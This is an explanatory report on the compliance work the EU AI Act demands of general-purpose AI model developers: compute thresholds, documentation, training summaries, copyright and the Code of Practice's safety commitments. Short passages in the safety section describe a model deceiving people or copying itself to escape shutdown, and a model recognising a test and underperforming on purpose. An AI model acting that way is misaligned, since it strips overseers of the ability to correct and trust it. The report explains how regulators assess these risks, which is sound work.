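# The compliance burden of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

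## What the Act requires of AI model developers, and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that screens job applicants, and the rules for a system depend on how risky its use is. Chapter V covers the models underlying such products, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral, and places duties on the companies that develop them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added this chapter to the Commission's proposal during the negotiations.

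Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose AI models have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce large-scale risks. The amount of work this creates depends first on who has to do it.

### Which models and which companies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, before any release. It sets no numerical threshold, so a small developer could read it closely and still not know whether the law applied.

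Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the amount of training data. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. A model of that size is small by current standards.

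The test is only indicative. A model that clearly does only one thing, such as transcribing speech or playing chess, can fall outside the rules even if its training used 10^24 FLOP. A model below the compute threshold is still covered if its abilities are unusually general.

Under the Act, the responsible company is the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or free of charge. A provider can do this by offering the model through a programming interface, uploading it to a public repository, or building it into a chatbot that Europeans can use. Purely internal use also counts as placing the model on the market if the internal process is essential to a service for other people. The rules apply wherever the provider is based, but a provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it.

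Many companies adapt someone else's model. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if they change the model significantly, and the indicative cutoff is one third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, an outside company would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP on its changes. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one in the upper tier. The Commission expected few modifications to reach these levels in 2025. A company that exceeds the cutoff has to document only its own changes and new training data, but if it started from an upper-tier model, it also takes on the upper-tier safety duties.

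### The two tiers

Article 53 of the Act applies to providers of all general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that qualify as free and open-source are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

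Article 55 adds duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", with no exemption for open-source models. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security.

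A model enters this upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since this is hard to measure before release, the Act presumes that any model with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute qualifies. That is a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

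The rules for counting training compute matter for companies near the threshold. Providers must include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Compute for safety testing does not count, so more testing cannot push a model over the threshold. When a developer distills a smaller model from a larger "parent" model, the compute that trained the parent does not count either. The rules allow estimates to be off by up to 30%.

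A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins, so notification can come months before the model is finished. The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Good safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the Commission's view is that a model still has systemic risk if it needs safeguards against it.

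*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission, gives several reasons for basing a threshold on compute. Compute correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before they build anything, outsiders can in principle verify it, and it tracks cost, so the rules fall mainly on companies with large budgets. The study also warns that the link with capability has weakened, because newer models gain much of their ability from techniques other than the initial training run. It recommends using such thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and updating the thresholds regularly. The Commission has not yet changed the Act's threshold, but it is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

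### How many companies this covers

There seems to be no official public count for either tier, so the numbers have to come from indirect evidence.

A fair guess is that several dozen companies provide general-purpose models. The best clue is a set of letters the Commission sent in August 2026, asking more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. The letters went only to developers that had not published the required training summary or had not answered informal questions, so the total is probably higher. Counts of models also support the guess. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), a database from a research group that tracks AI development, listed 127 models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP by 2024 and 94 more that probably did. These figures don't give the number of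 providers, because one company can have many models and some of the models were never offered in Europe.

The upper tier is much smaller. Older estimates put it at 5 to 15 companies. A later list from Epoch AI, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and they come from 12 developers:

- in the United States, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA and Inflection
- in China, ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei
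- Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia

This count covers developers worldwide, but the Act applies only to those that place a model on the EU market. The count is also uncertain. Aramco, Inflection and Huawei are included only for models at 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, at or just above the threshold. Where developers disclose little, Epoch estimates compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch could not determine whether another 22 models are above the threshold.

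The tier has very likely grown since then. Extrapolating the trend up to 2025, Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the Act's threshold, by the start of 2027. The number of companies may not grow as much, since the same few developers release most of the models. A reasonable working estimate for late 2026 is a dozen or so upper-tier providers, perhaps somewhat more. A higher threshold after the review would shrink the tier.

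### The dates

The duties became legally binding on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, spent that year on informal cooperation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Office would treat companies that had signed the official code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they had not yet implemented all of it.

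Enforcement powers, including the power to fine, followed on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

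Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission defines a model's life as beginning with its large initial training run, and counts everything the same provider later does to it, before or after release, as part of the same model. On this reading, a company that released a model in June 2025 and has refined it since has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The later deadline does not apply to a successor built on a new training run. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them where that is impossible or where the missing information would be disproportionately hard to recover, as long as they disclose and justify the gap.

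Evidence about the burden is still limited because the duties have applied for only about 16 months, with enforcement for the last four, and many older models have not yet had to comply.

### What the Code of Practice is in law

The Act describes its duties in broad terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 ("the Code"), drafted by independent experts, sets out what a company should do day to day. It has chapters on Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security, the last of which is relevant only to upper-tier providers. A provider that signs one or more chapters is called a signatory.

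Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the member states have assessed it as adequate, so a provider can use it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission says it will concentrate on checking whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties that chapter covers.

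A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all the same duties under the Act. It must show by other adequate means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's point by point. The European Commission also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. This makes signing the easier route for most companies, though it is hard to call the extra requests a penalty.

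Still, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. EU product law has a stronger instrument in harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must initially assume that it complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Code carries no such presumption. By that month the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines are not binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A cautious company may therefore do more than the Code sets out, because it cannot yet be sure that following the Code is enough.

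### What "burden" can mean

People who argue about the burden of these rules are often measuring different things. The most important distinction is between gross burden, which is all the work the rules call for, and added burden, which is only the work a developer would not have done without them. Gross burden is easier to estimate, since one can list the tasks and work out what each would cost. Judging whether the law slows companies down or costs them money requires an estimate of added burden, but that depends on what a company would have done without the law, which nobody can observe directly.

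Work can also be one-off or recurring, and it can grow with the number of companies or with the number of models. The guidelines settle part of this:

| Duty | Providers covered | Counted per | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All, with open-source exemptions | Model | Once, then kept up to date |
| Copyright policy | All | Company, if it chooses one policy for all its models | Set up once, then applied throughout |
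| Summary of training content | All | Model | Once, with some updates |
| Notification to the Commission | Upper tier | Model | Once, as a rule |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Upper tier | Model, though some safeguards can serve several | Continuous |

The Commission treats later versions of a model as the same model, so a developer that updates one model every few weeks must keep its documents and risk assessment current but does not have to redo them from scratch each time.

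Finally, staff time is different from calendar delay. Staff time is usually measured in person-months, each equal to one person working full time for a month. Calendar delay is how long a release is pushed back, and it can occur without extra staff time, or the reverse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upper-tier developer spends ten person-months testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before release. This is the gross burden. If the company would have done nine of those person-months without the law, the added burden is one. That person-month delays the release by a month if one employee spends it finishing a report for the AI Office when everything else is ready, but causes no delay if the employee writes the report while colleagues are still working on the model. The ten person-months are about 0.04% of a year's work for a company of 2,000 people and 1.7% for a company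 of 50.

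## The documentation and copyright work required for every general-purpose model

Article 53 describes its four duties in a few lines. The detail that determines the workload is in the Code's Transparency chapter, its Copyright chapter, and the Commission's template for the summary of training content. The template is mandatory, but a company that has not signed the two chapters, such as xAI, can meet the duties they cover by other means.

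### The Model Documentation Form

Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* provides a single form for the information the Act requires providers to document for the authorities and for downstream companies, which build the model into their own products. Signatories can use another format, but they must have all the information ready when the model goes on the EU market.

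Much of the form consists of short factual entries. The general section covers names, release dates, proof that a copy of the model is authentic, and any earlier model that this one modifies. The section on model properties covers the architecture (in about 20 words), the main design choices (in about 100), the number of parameters, and the types and maximum sizes of input and output. Other sections cover licences, distribution channels, intended uses, and the hardware and software a customer needs. Someone who knows the product could probably complete most of this from existing manuals and terms of service.

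The sections on training need input from engineers. The recommended length is 400 words for the stages of training and 200 for the reasons behind key decisions. Training data takes up the most space, at about 1,400 words in total. Providers must state how much data they used and describe how they obtained, selected and cleaned it, what subjects and regions it covers, and how they looked for bias and for unsuitable material such as child sexual abuse images. For bias and unsuitable material, they only have to describe the methods they used, "if any", so the form itself does not require them to build new filters.

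For compute, a provider records how long training took, how many days of work each type of chip did, and the total number of operations. For energy, it reports the megawatt-hours used in training and the computation needed for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process). The provider may estimate training compute and training energy. A provider that rents its chips and cannot get the necessary information from the cloud company may write "N/A" for training energy, but must state what is missing.

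The recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words, or roughly six pages. This is a modest writing task if the company kept good records during training.

The form has separate columns for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream companies. Providers must give downstream companies their share without being asked. This share covers the architecture, intended uses, technical requirements and data cleaning, and makes up about 1,100 of the 3,000 words. Only the authorities receive the details of the training process, compute and energy, and only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and recipients must keep the information confidential.

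The precision required for some figures also depends on who receives them. The AI Office gets the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream companies get a range, such as 5 to 15 billion. For training compute, the AI Office gets two significant figures and national authorities get only the order of magnitude. A provider may therefore need up to three versions of the document, though producing them from one set of records should take little time.

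Several duties continue after release:

- The provider must publish contact details for requests. OpenAI has a contact address on a help page about the Act.
- The AI Office sets a deadline in each request it sends, and it can ask for necessary information beyond what is in the form.
- Downstream companies can ask for further information that they need to understand the model or to comply with the Act themselves. The provider has 14 days to answer, except in exceptional circumstances.
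- The provider must update the documentation when the model changes, and keep old versions until 10 years after the model's release.

The cost of the 14-day rule is the hardest of these to estimate, because it depends on how many customers ask and how unusual their questions are. A provider with thousands of business customers could get many requests, but one standard answer may serve most of them.

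### The public summary of training content

The form is largely confidential, but every provider must also publish a summary of the content used to train its model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary includes. It covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning, and all types of data, copyrighted or not.

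The template has three sections. The general section identifies the provider and the model, and covers the languages in the data and the latest date of collection. It also gives the amount of each type of data in broad ranges. For text, the choices are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

The section on data sources is the longest, and the detail varies with the source:

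- **Public datasets:** the provider must name and link to every large one. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data used for that type of content.
- **Licensed data:** the provider only has to say whether it has commercial licences and for what types of content.
- **Other private datasets:** it must name the main ones if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describe them in general terms.
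- **Websites it crawled itself:** it must name its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), describe how they behave, give the period of collection, and list the most important domains.
- **User data and synthetic data:** it must describe which of its services supplied user data, and name any models on the market whose output it used for training.

The last section covers what the provider did to respect copyright opt-outs and to remove illegal content.

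The list of domains is the most demanding item. Large companies must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If the training data came from 2 million domains, a large company would have to list 200,000 of them and a small one only 1,000. The provider can supply the list as a downloadable file, which a fairly simple program can produce if the provider stored a web address with each page. If the addresses were lost while engineers filtered and merged the data, someone has to trace them.

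A provider can avoid listing the websites in its training data by using crawls that others have compiled. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a public dataset, so the provider names it but does not have to list the sites in it.

The summary must be online by the time the model reaches the EU market. If further training on new data makes the summary out of date, the provider updates it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Models can share one summary if its content would be identical for each. A summary for a modified version covers only the added training data.

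The Commission describes the template as simple and says it avoids unnecessary burden, but the notice gives no estimate of hours or costs.

### What providers have published

Examples of these summaries include OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its open-source Apertus 1.5 models.

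| Summary | Length | Public datasets named | Websites the provider crawled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 7 pages | 1 (Common Crawl) | Broad categories, such as patent repositories and legal resources |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 8 pages, including a cover | 1 (Common Crawl) | Broad categories, plus endings such as .com and .org |
| Swiss National AI Institute, Apertus 1.5 | 8 pages | 18 | None; the summary confirms the use of crawlers without giving details |

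The lengths are similar, partly because the template's headings and questions fill much of the space. The blank template is already six pages long, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Many of the companies' answers are a sentence or two. Anthropic, for instance, describes its private datasets as covering "diverse domains and content types".

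Later summaries probably take less time to write than the first, because companies can reuse text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), dated 29 and 30 July, explain the models' origins in the same words as the summary for GPT-6 Astra. Companies also differ in how many summaries they write. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found in an August 2026 post, *Enforcement day is here!*, that Google had published single summaries for whole model families, while Anthropic and Mistral had written separate ones for models in the same family.

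These documents are weak evidence of what full compliance would take, though. The lab had found 39 summaries by then, and no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, which is likely the item that needs the most data work.

The AI Accountability Lab also grades the summaries in its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*. Apertus 1.5 has a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+. A low grade does not prove a breach of the law, because the scoring rewards optional information. The list has since grown to 80 summaries, plus 46 models that the lab thinks should have a summary but for which it found none.

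The best grades went mostly to small or publicly backed developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss institute, so a small team can clearly produce the summary. But these developers often have simpler disclosures to make. Apertus was trained mainly on public datasets, and Blankvoort and colleagues note that Bria AI, another high scorer, trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. The difficulty of the summary seems to depend more on the type of data than on the size of the company.

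Uncertainty about what counts as a good answer may add some work. Blankvoort and colleagues had trouble defining an ideal response to each item because the Commission had not explained why it chose those items. The Apertus team told them that their grading method could help small and open-source developers complete the template.

### The copyright policy

A 2019 EU directive, which predates the AI Act, allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis, known as text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has expressly opted out. The Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including these opt-outs. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) turns this requirement into five measures.

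**Policy (Measure 1.1).** Signatories write a single document that covers all their models, keep it up to date and assign people to carry it out. This is drafting work, mostly for lawyers. The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary but does not require it.

**Lawful crawling (Measure 1.2).** Crawlers must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also skip websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. The EU is to publish links to the official lists of these sites. Engineers have to build the exclusions into the crawler and update them as the lists change. OpenAI's summary mentions a US government list of piracy sites as a signal for which sites to exclude, but no European list.

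Measure 1.3 requires signatories' crawlers to obey opt-outs in robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may collect from a website. This is easy because the format is old and well known. Signatories must also follow other machine-readable opt-outs, such as information embedded in an image file, once either a standards body has adopted them, or rightsholders widely use them and EU-level discussions have produced general agreement on them. This requirement is open-ended, since each new format could mean changing the crawler. They must also publish information about their crawlers and offer automatic notice of changes, for example through a web feed.

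**Infringing output (Measure 1.4).** Signatories need "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against a model unlawfully reproducing protected training content. They must also ban infringing uses in their terms of service, or warn users in the documentation if the model is open-source. A lawyer can write the ban in a few sentences, but the safeguards require engineering work that may have to begin before training. For Apertus, the Swiss National AI Institute used Goldfish loss. A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a text. Goldfish loss skips about one token in 50, so the model never learns to predict those tokens from the original and has difficulty reciting long passages word for word.

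**Complaints (Measure 1.5).** Signatories must give rightsholders a contact point and a way to submit complaints electronically. They must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered. Investigating whether the company respected a particular publisher's opt-out may be harder than setting up a web form, and the company can't control how many complaints it receives.

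The chapter says that measures should be proportionate to a provider's size, with particular regard for small companies, but does not list which steps a small company can skip. Following the chapter does not prove that a provider complies with copyright law, which is for the courts to decide. A cautious company would do some of this legal work even without the AI Act, because copyright law would still apply.

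### Opt-outs for data already collected

One objection to these rules is that developers cannot realistically honour opt-outs for material they collected years ago. A news site might block AI crawlers in 2026, after its articles have been copied into several datasets and used to train a model.

The Code requires less than this objection implies. Measures 1.2 and 1.3 apply to crawling by a signatory or on its behalf, and cover only the opt-outs in place at the time. On a plain reading, a later opt-out stops future crawling but does not require the company to delete earlier copies. For data that third parties crawled, the Code adds no equivalent commitment and leaves the matter to copyright law. The provider must still describe in its public summary how it or its dataset suppliers respected opt-outs.

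The transition rule further eases the burden for models released before August 2025, and the European Commission also accepts justified gaps in their training summaries. But the rule does not help with a new model trained on old data.

Apertus is a useful test of what is practical for such new models. The Swiss team identified websites that had blocked at least one common AI crawler by January 2025 and removed them from all the earlier crawls in its data, going back to 2013. The data contained trillions of tokens of text, and the team had not signed the Code's copyright commitments. OpenAI also checks public web datasets for opt-outs where the signals are available for the domains in them.

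So filtering old data before training is feasible, at least when the dataset still contains web addresses. The filtering is incomplete, because removing a newspaper's website does not remove copies of its articles from other sites. The Swiss team's filter for images also covered only sites already on its list. Removing a work's influence from a finished model is much harder, but the Code does not require it. The objection would be stronger against copyright law if courts decide that later opt-outs or third-party data create liability.

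### Open-source models and authorised representatives

Under the Act's partial exemption for open-source models, providers below the upper tier do not need to complete the Model Documentation Form. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and the developer must publish the model's weights (its learned parameters) and information about its architecture and use.

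The open-source exemption removes only some of the work. To qualify, a developer must publish part of the information in the form, and it must still produce the training summary and copyright policy, which involve most of the engineering. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) also repeats an earlier criticism by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker that it is unclear how open a model must be to qualify. A developer unsure whether its model qualifies might prepare the full documentation anyway.

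Providers outside the EU that need an authorised representative must appoint one in writing before they release a model in the EU. The representative checks that the provider has prepared its documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for 10 years, and answers the AI Office. It must end the arrangement if it believes the provider is breaking the rules, so it has reason to examine the provider's evidence. The provider takes on a contract, a fee and some continuing correspondence.

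Large foreign companies can avoid appointing an authorised representative by making an EU subsidiary the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic both name Irish companies as the provider in their summaries and mark the representative as not applicable.

### One-off, per-model and continuous tasks

The legal texts show which tasks are required, but not how many hours they take. The same 3,000-word form might take a few days at a company with good training records and far longer at one that has to reconstruct them. The crawler rules add little work for a company whose crawlers already obey robots.txt, and none for one that does not crawl. The table uses the Code's measures, but a company that has not signed the Code may organise its copyright work differently.

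| Task | Main type of work | How often | Open-source models below the upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the Model Documentation Form | Drafting and collecting records | Per model | Exempt |
| Update the form and keep old versions for 10 years | Record-keeping | Continuous | Exempt |
| Answer requests about the documentation | Drafting and technical support | Continuous | Exempt |
| Publish the training summary | Drafting and data analysis | Per model, unless models share one | Required |
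| Update the training summary | Drafting | Continuous, at least every six months if new training data changes it | Required |
| Write the copyright policy and assign responsibility | Drafting | One-off, with updates | Required |
| Make crawlers respect paywalls, piracy lists and opt-outs | Engineering | One-off set-up, then continuous | Required if the provider crawls |
| Prevent infringing output | Engineering | Per model, though some safeguards can serve several | Required |
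| Ban infringing uses in the terms of service | Drafting | One-off | A warning in the documentation instead |
| Handle copyright complaints | Legal and technical support | Continuous | Required |
| Appoint an authorised representative, if outside the EU | Contract and correspondence | One-off, then continuous | Exempt |

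## The added safety work required for the most capable models

Providers of upper-tier models must also do the safety work required by Article 55. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, expands the Act's short list of these duties into ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter, which is 40 pages long with its appendices.

Companies that reject the chapter have the same legal duties as signatories, so it is the best available list of the work for them too. Signatories acknowledge in the chapter's opening pages that these tasks "merit significant investment of time and resources", but it gives no estimate of either.

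### The Framework

Commitment 1 is to write and follow a Safety and Security Framework ("Framework"), a company-wide document on how the company assesses and limits systemic risks. It has to cover:

- when during development the company will run quick safety tests, and why it chose those points
- which levels of risk, or "tiers", it distinguishes, and how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable
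- what safeguards it would need at each tier
- when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions, and how
- who is responsible for each part of the process
- how it will update the document

Much of this work is drafting, and companies can start from a template. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is free to copy and draws mainly on this chapter. METR warns that the template may not fully meet the Code.

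The forecasts take more thought, because the company has to state its assumptions and uncertainties. It can give a range of dates and combine its estimates with those of other providers. The tiers have the largest consequences, because the company must be able to measure them and then act on the result.

The company must also review the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that it no longer works. In each review, the company assesses whether it has followed the Framework and whether the Framework suits the models planned for the next year. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of every version within five business days of final approval.

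### Identifying and analysing the risks

Under Commitment 2, every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model could make it much easier to carry out an attack with such materials, or make an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself.
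- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks. It lists possible risks in five broad areas (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), then picks out those that are specific to the most advanced models and could have a large impact in the EU. Candidates range from major accidents to privacy violations and the concentration of power. The company has to analyse each selected risk separately, so each one adds work.

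In that analysis, under Commitment 3, the company gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, estimates how likely and how severe it would be, and keeps monitoring after release.

For cyber offence, a company might start with a scenario in which criminals use the model to break into hospital networks. It would study past attacks and what competing models can do, test how well its own model finds and exploits software flaws, and trace the steps from those abilities to a hospital shutting down. Its estimate of the risk could be a single word, such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. The Code allows either, though the second could take far more work.

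### Time, access and staff for testing

Appendix 3 contains the rules for the evaluations in a full risk assessment. The quick tests a company runs during development do not have to meet them.

A full evaluation must include elicitation, which means trying hard to get the most out of the model. Testers may have to retrain the model, refine their prompts, or give it software tools and extra computing time. They must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give it the kind of tools it will have in real products. They also have to reduce the chance that the model recognises a test and underperforms on purpose. If the company relies on safeguards to keep a risk acceptable, it must test those as well, including against people trying to break them. This takes much more engineering than running a standard set of questions.

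The appendix also covers what the testing team needs:

- **Expertise:** technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk. Examples of suitable qualifications are a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method that the person developed, or three years of work in the field.
- **Access:** the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and, where appropriate, its internal calculations.
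- **Information:** the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results, as appropriate.
- **Support:** enough computing power for long and repeated tests, enough staff, and engineers to fix bugs that could make the model look weaker than it is.
- **Time:** enough to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code's example is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

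Those 20 business days are the closest the Code comes to quantifying evaluation effort. The Code doesn't specify a team size, so nobody can convert them into person-months. They also don't translate directly into a four-week delay, because a team can build its tests before the final model is ready. The time needed also depends on how many teams work at once. If each of the four specified risks takes one team four weeks to test, four teams working in parallel would finish in four weeks, while a single team would need 16.

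### Outside evaluators

Besides its own testing, a company must normally have independent external evaluators test the model for each risk. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company, and they need adequate access, information, time and support. The company may not store or analyse their inputs to the model or the outputs they get without their permission.

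Finding suitable evaluators can take a while. The Code's example of an adequate search is an early public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company can still go ahead with a release without outside tests, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

Companies cannot yet be sure which evaluators count as qualified and independent. The Code does not specify, for instance, how much an evaluator can earn from one developer before it becomes financially dependent. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on these criteria. The Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and its views may still change.

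### Deciding whether to release, and adding safeguards

Under Commitment 4, a company goes ahead with a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The company sets the criteria itself but must justify them in its Framework. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached.

The company must also leave a safety margin. Suppose its highest tier for cyber offence covers models that can break into a well-defended network without help, and tests put a new model just below that tier. The testers may have missed some abilities, and later improvements could add more. To allow for this, the company might treat the model as if it had already reached the tier.

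If a risk is not acceptable, the company has to hold back or restrict the release as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. This loop could cause a long delay, since the Code sets no limit on the number of rounds. The Code also allows a partial release, so a company could offer the model to a small group of vetted users while it works on safeguards for everyone else.

Commitment 5 covers safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, blocking harmful requests, and training the model to refuse them. The company chooses the methods, but they have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

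### Security

Commitment 6 is to protect the model against theft and unauthorised access. The company must at least plan for insiders and for a hostile outside group, which the Code describes as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Appendix 4 lists measures in five areas:

| Area | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor login, email filtering, rules for portable drives, regular software updates |
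| Stored copies of the model | A register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, restricted entry to data centres |
| Software that can reach the weights | A short list of authorised people and programs, checked at least every six months; security reviews; limits on how fast data can leave |
| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments for running models, checks for tampering with training data |
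| Checking that it works | Simulated attacks, rewards for people who report flaws, outside reviews where internal expertise falls short, a team that responds to alerts |

Most software companies will already have some of these cybersecurity measures, such as multi-factor login and regular updates. Others, such as confidential computing, need specialised engineering. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect the model's weights even while a processor is using them. Much of the investment serves all of a company's models, so its cost should not rise in proportion to the number of releases. When the Code came out, the European Commission cited the cybersecurity measures as an example of work that signatories might need time to complete.

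A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase measures in as its models become more capable. The whole commitment does not apply to any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, presumably because a thief would gain little new by stealing it. The commitment also stops applying to a model once the company publishes that model's weights.

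### The Model Report

Commitment 7 brings the results together in a Safety and Security Model Report ("Model Report"), which the company prepares for the AI Office before release. It includes:

- **The model:** how the company built it, what it can do, how people are likely to use it, which versions are available, and what rules it should follow, including the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.
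- **The decision:** why the company considers the risks acceptable, how large the safety margins are, what could make this reasoning fail, and how the company decided to proceed.
- **The evidence:** how the company identified and estimated the risks, all the relevant test results, how it ran the tests, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
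- **The protection:** all safety and security measures, why the company considers them sufficient, and the limitations of the safety measures.
- **Outside reports:** any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, with an explanation of how the company chose its evaluators or why it had none.
- **Future plans and changes:** how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and any new techniques that could change the risks, such as a training method that makes a model's written reasoning harder to read.

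Unlike the Model Documentation Form, the Model Report has no recommended length. A company that keeps good test records can assemble much of the evidence from them. The justification for the decision needs more judgement, and the company has to update the report if that justification stops being convincing.

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless a national security law that applies to the company requires redactions. EU confidentiality rules protect what the company submits. A company that also publishes a summary needs a second version that leaves out sensitive information.

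### Named responsibilities

Commitment 8 requires a company to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing the handling of systemic risk, managing the risks directly, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the whole process is adequate. The company must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a culture in which employees can raise concerns.

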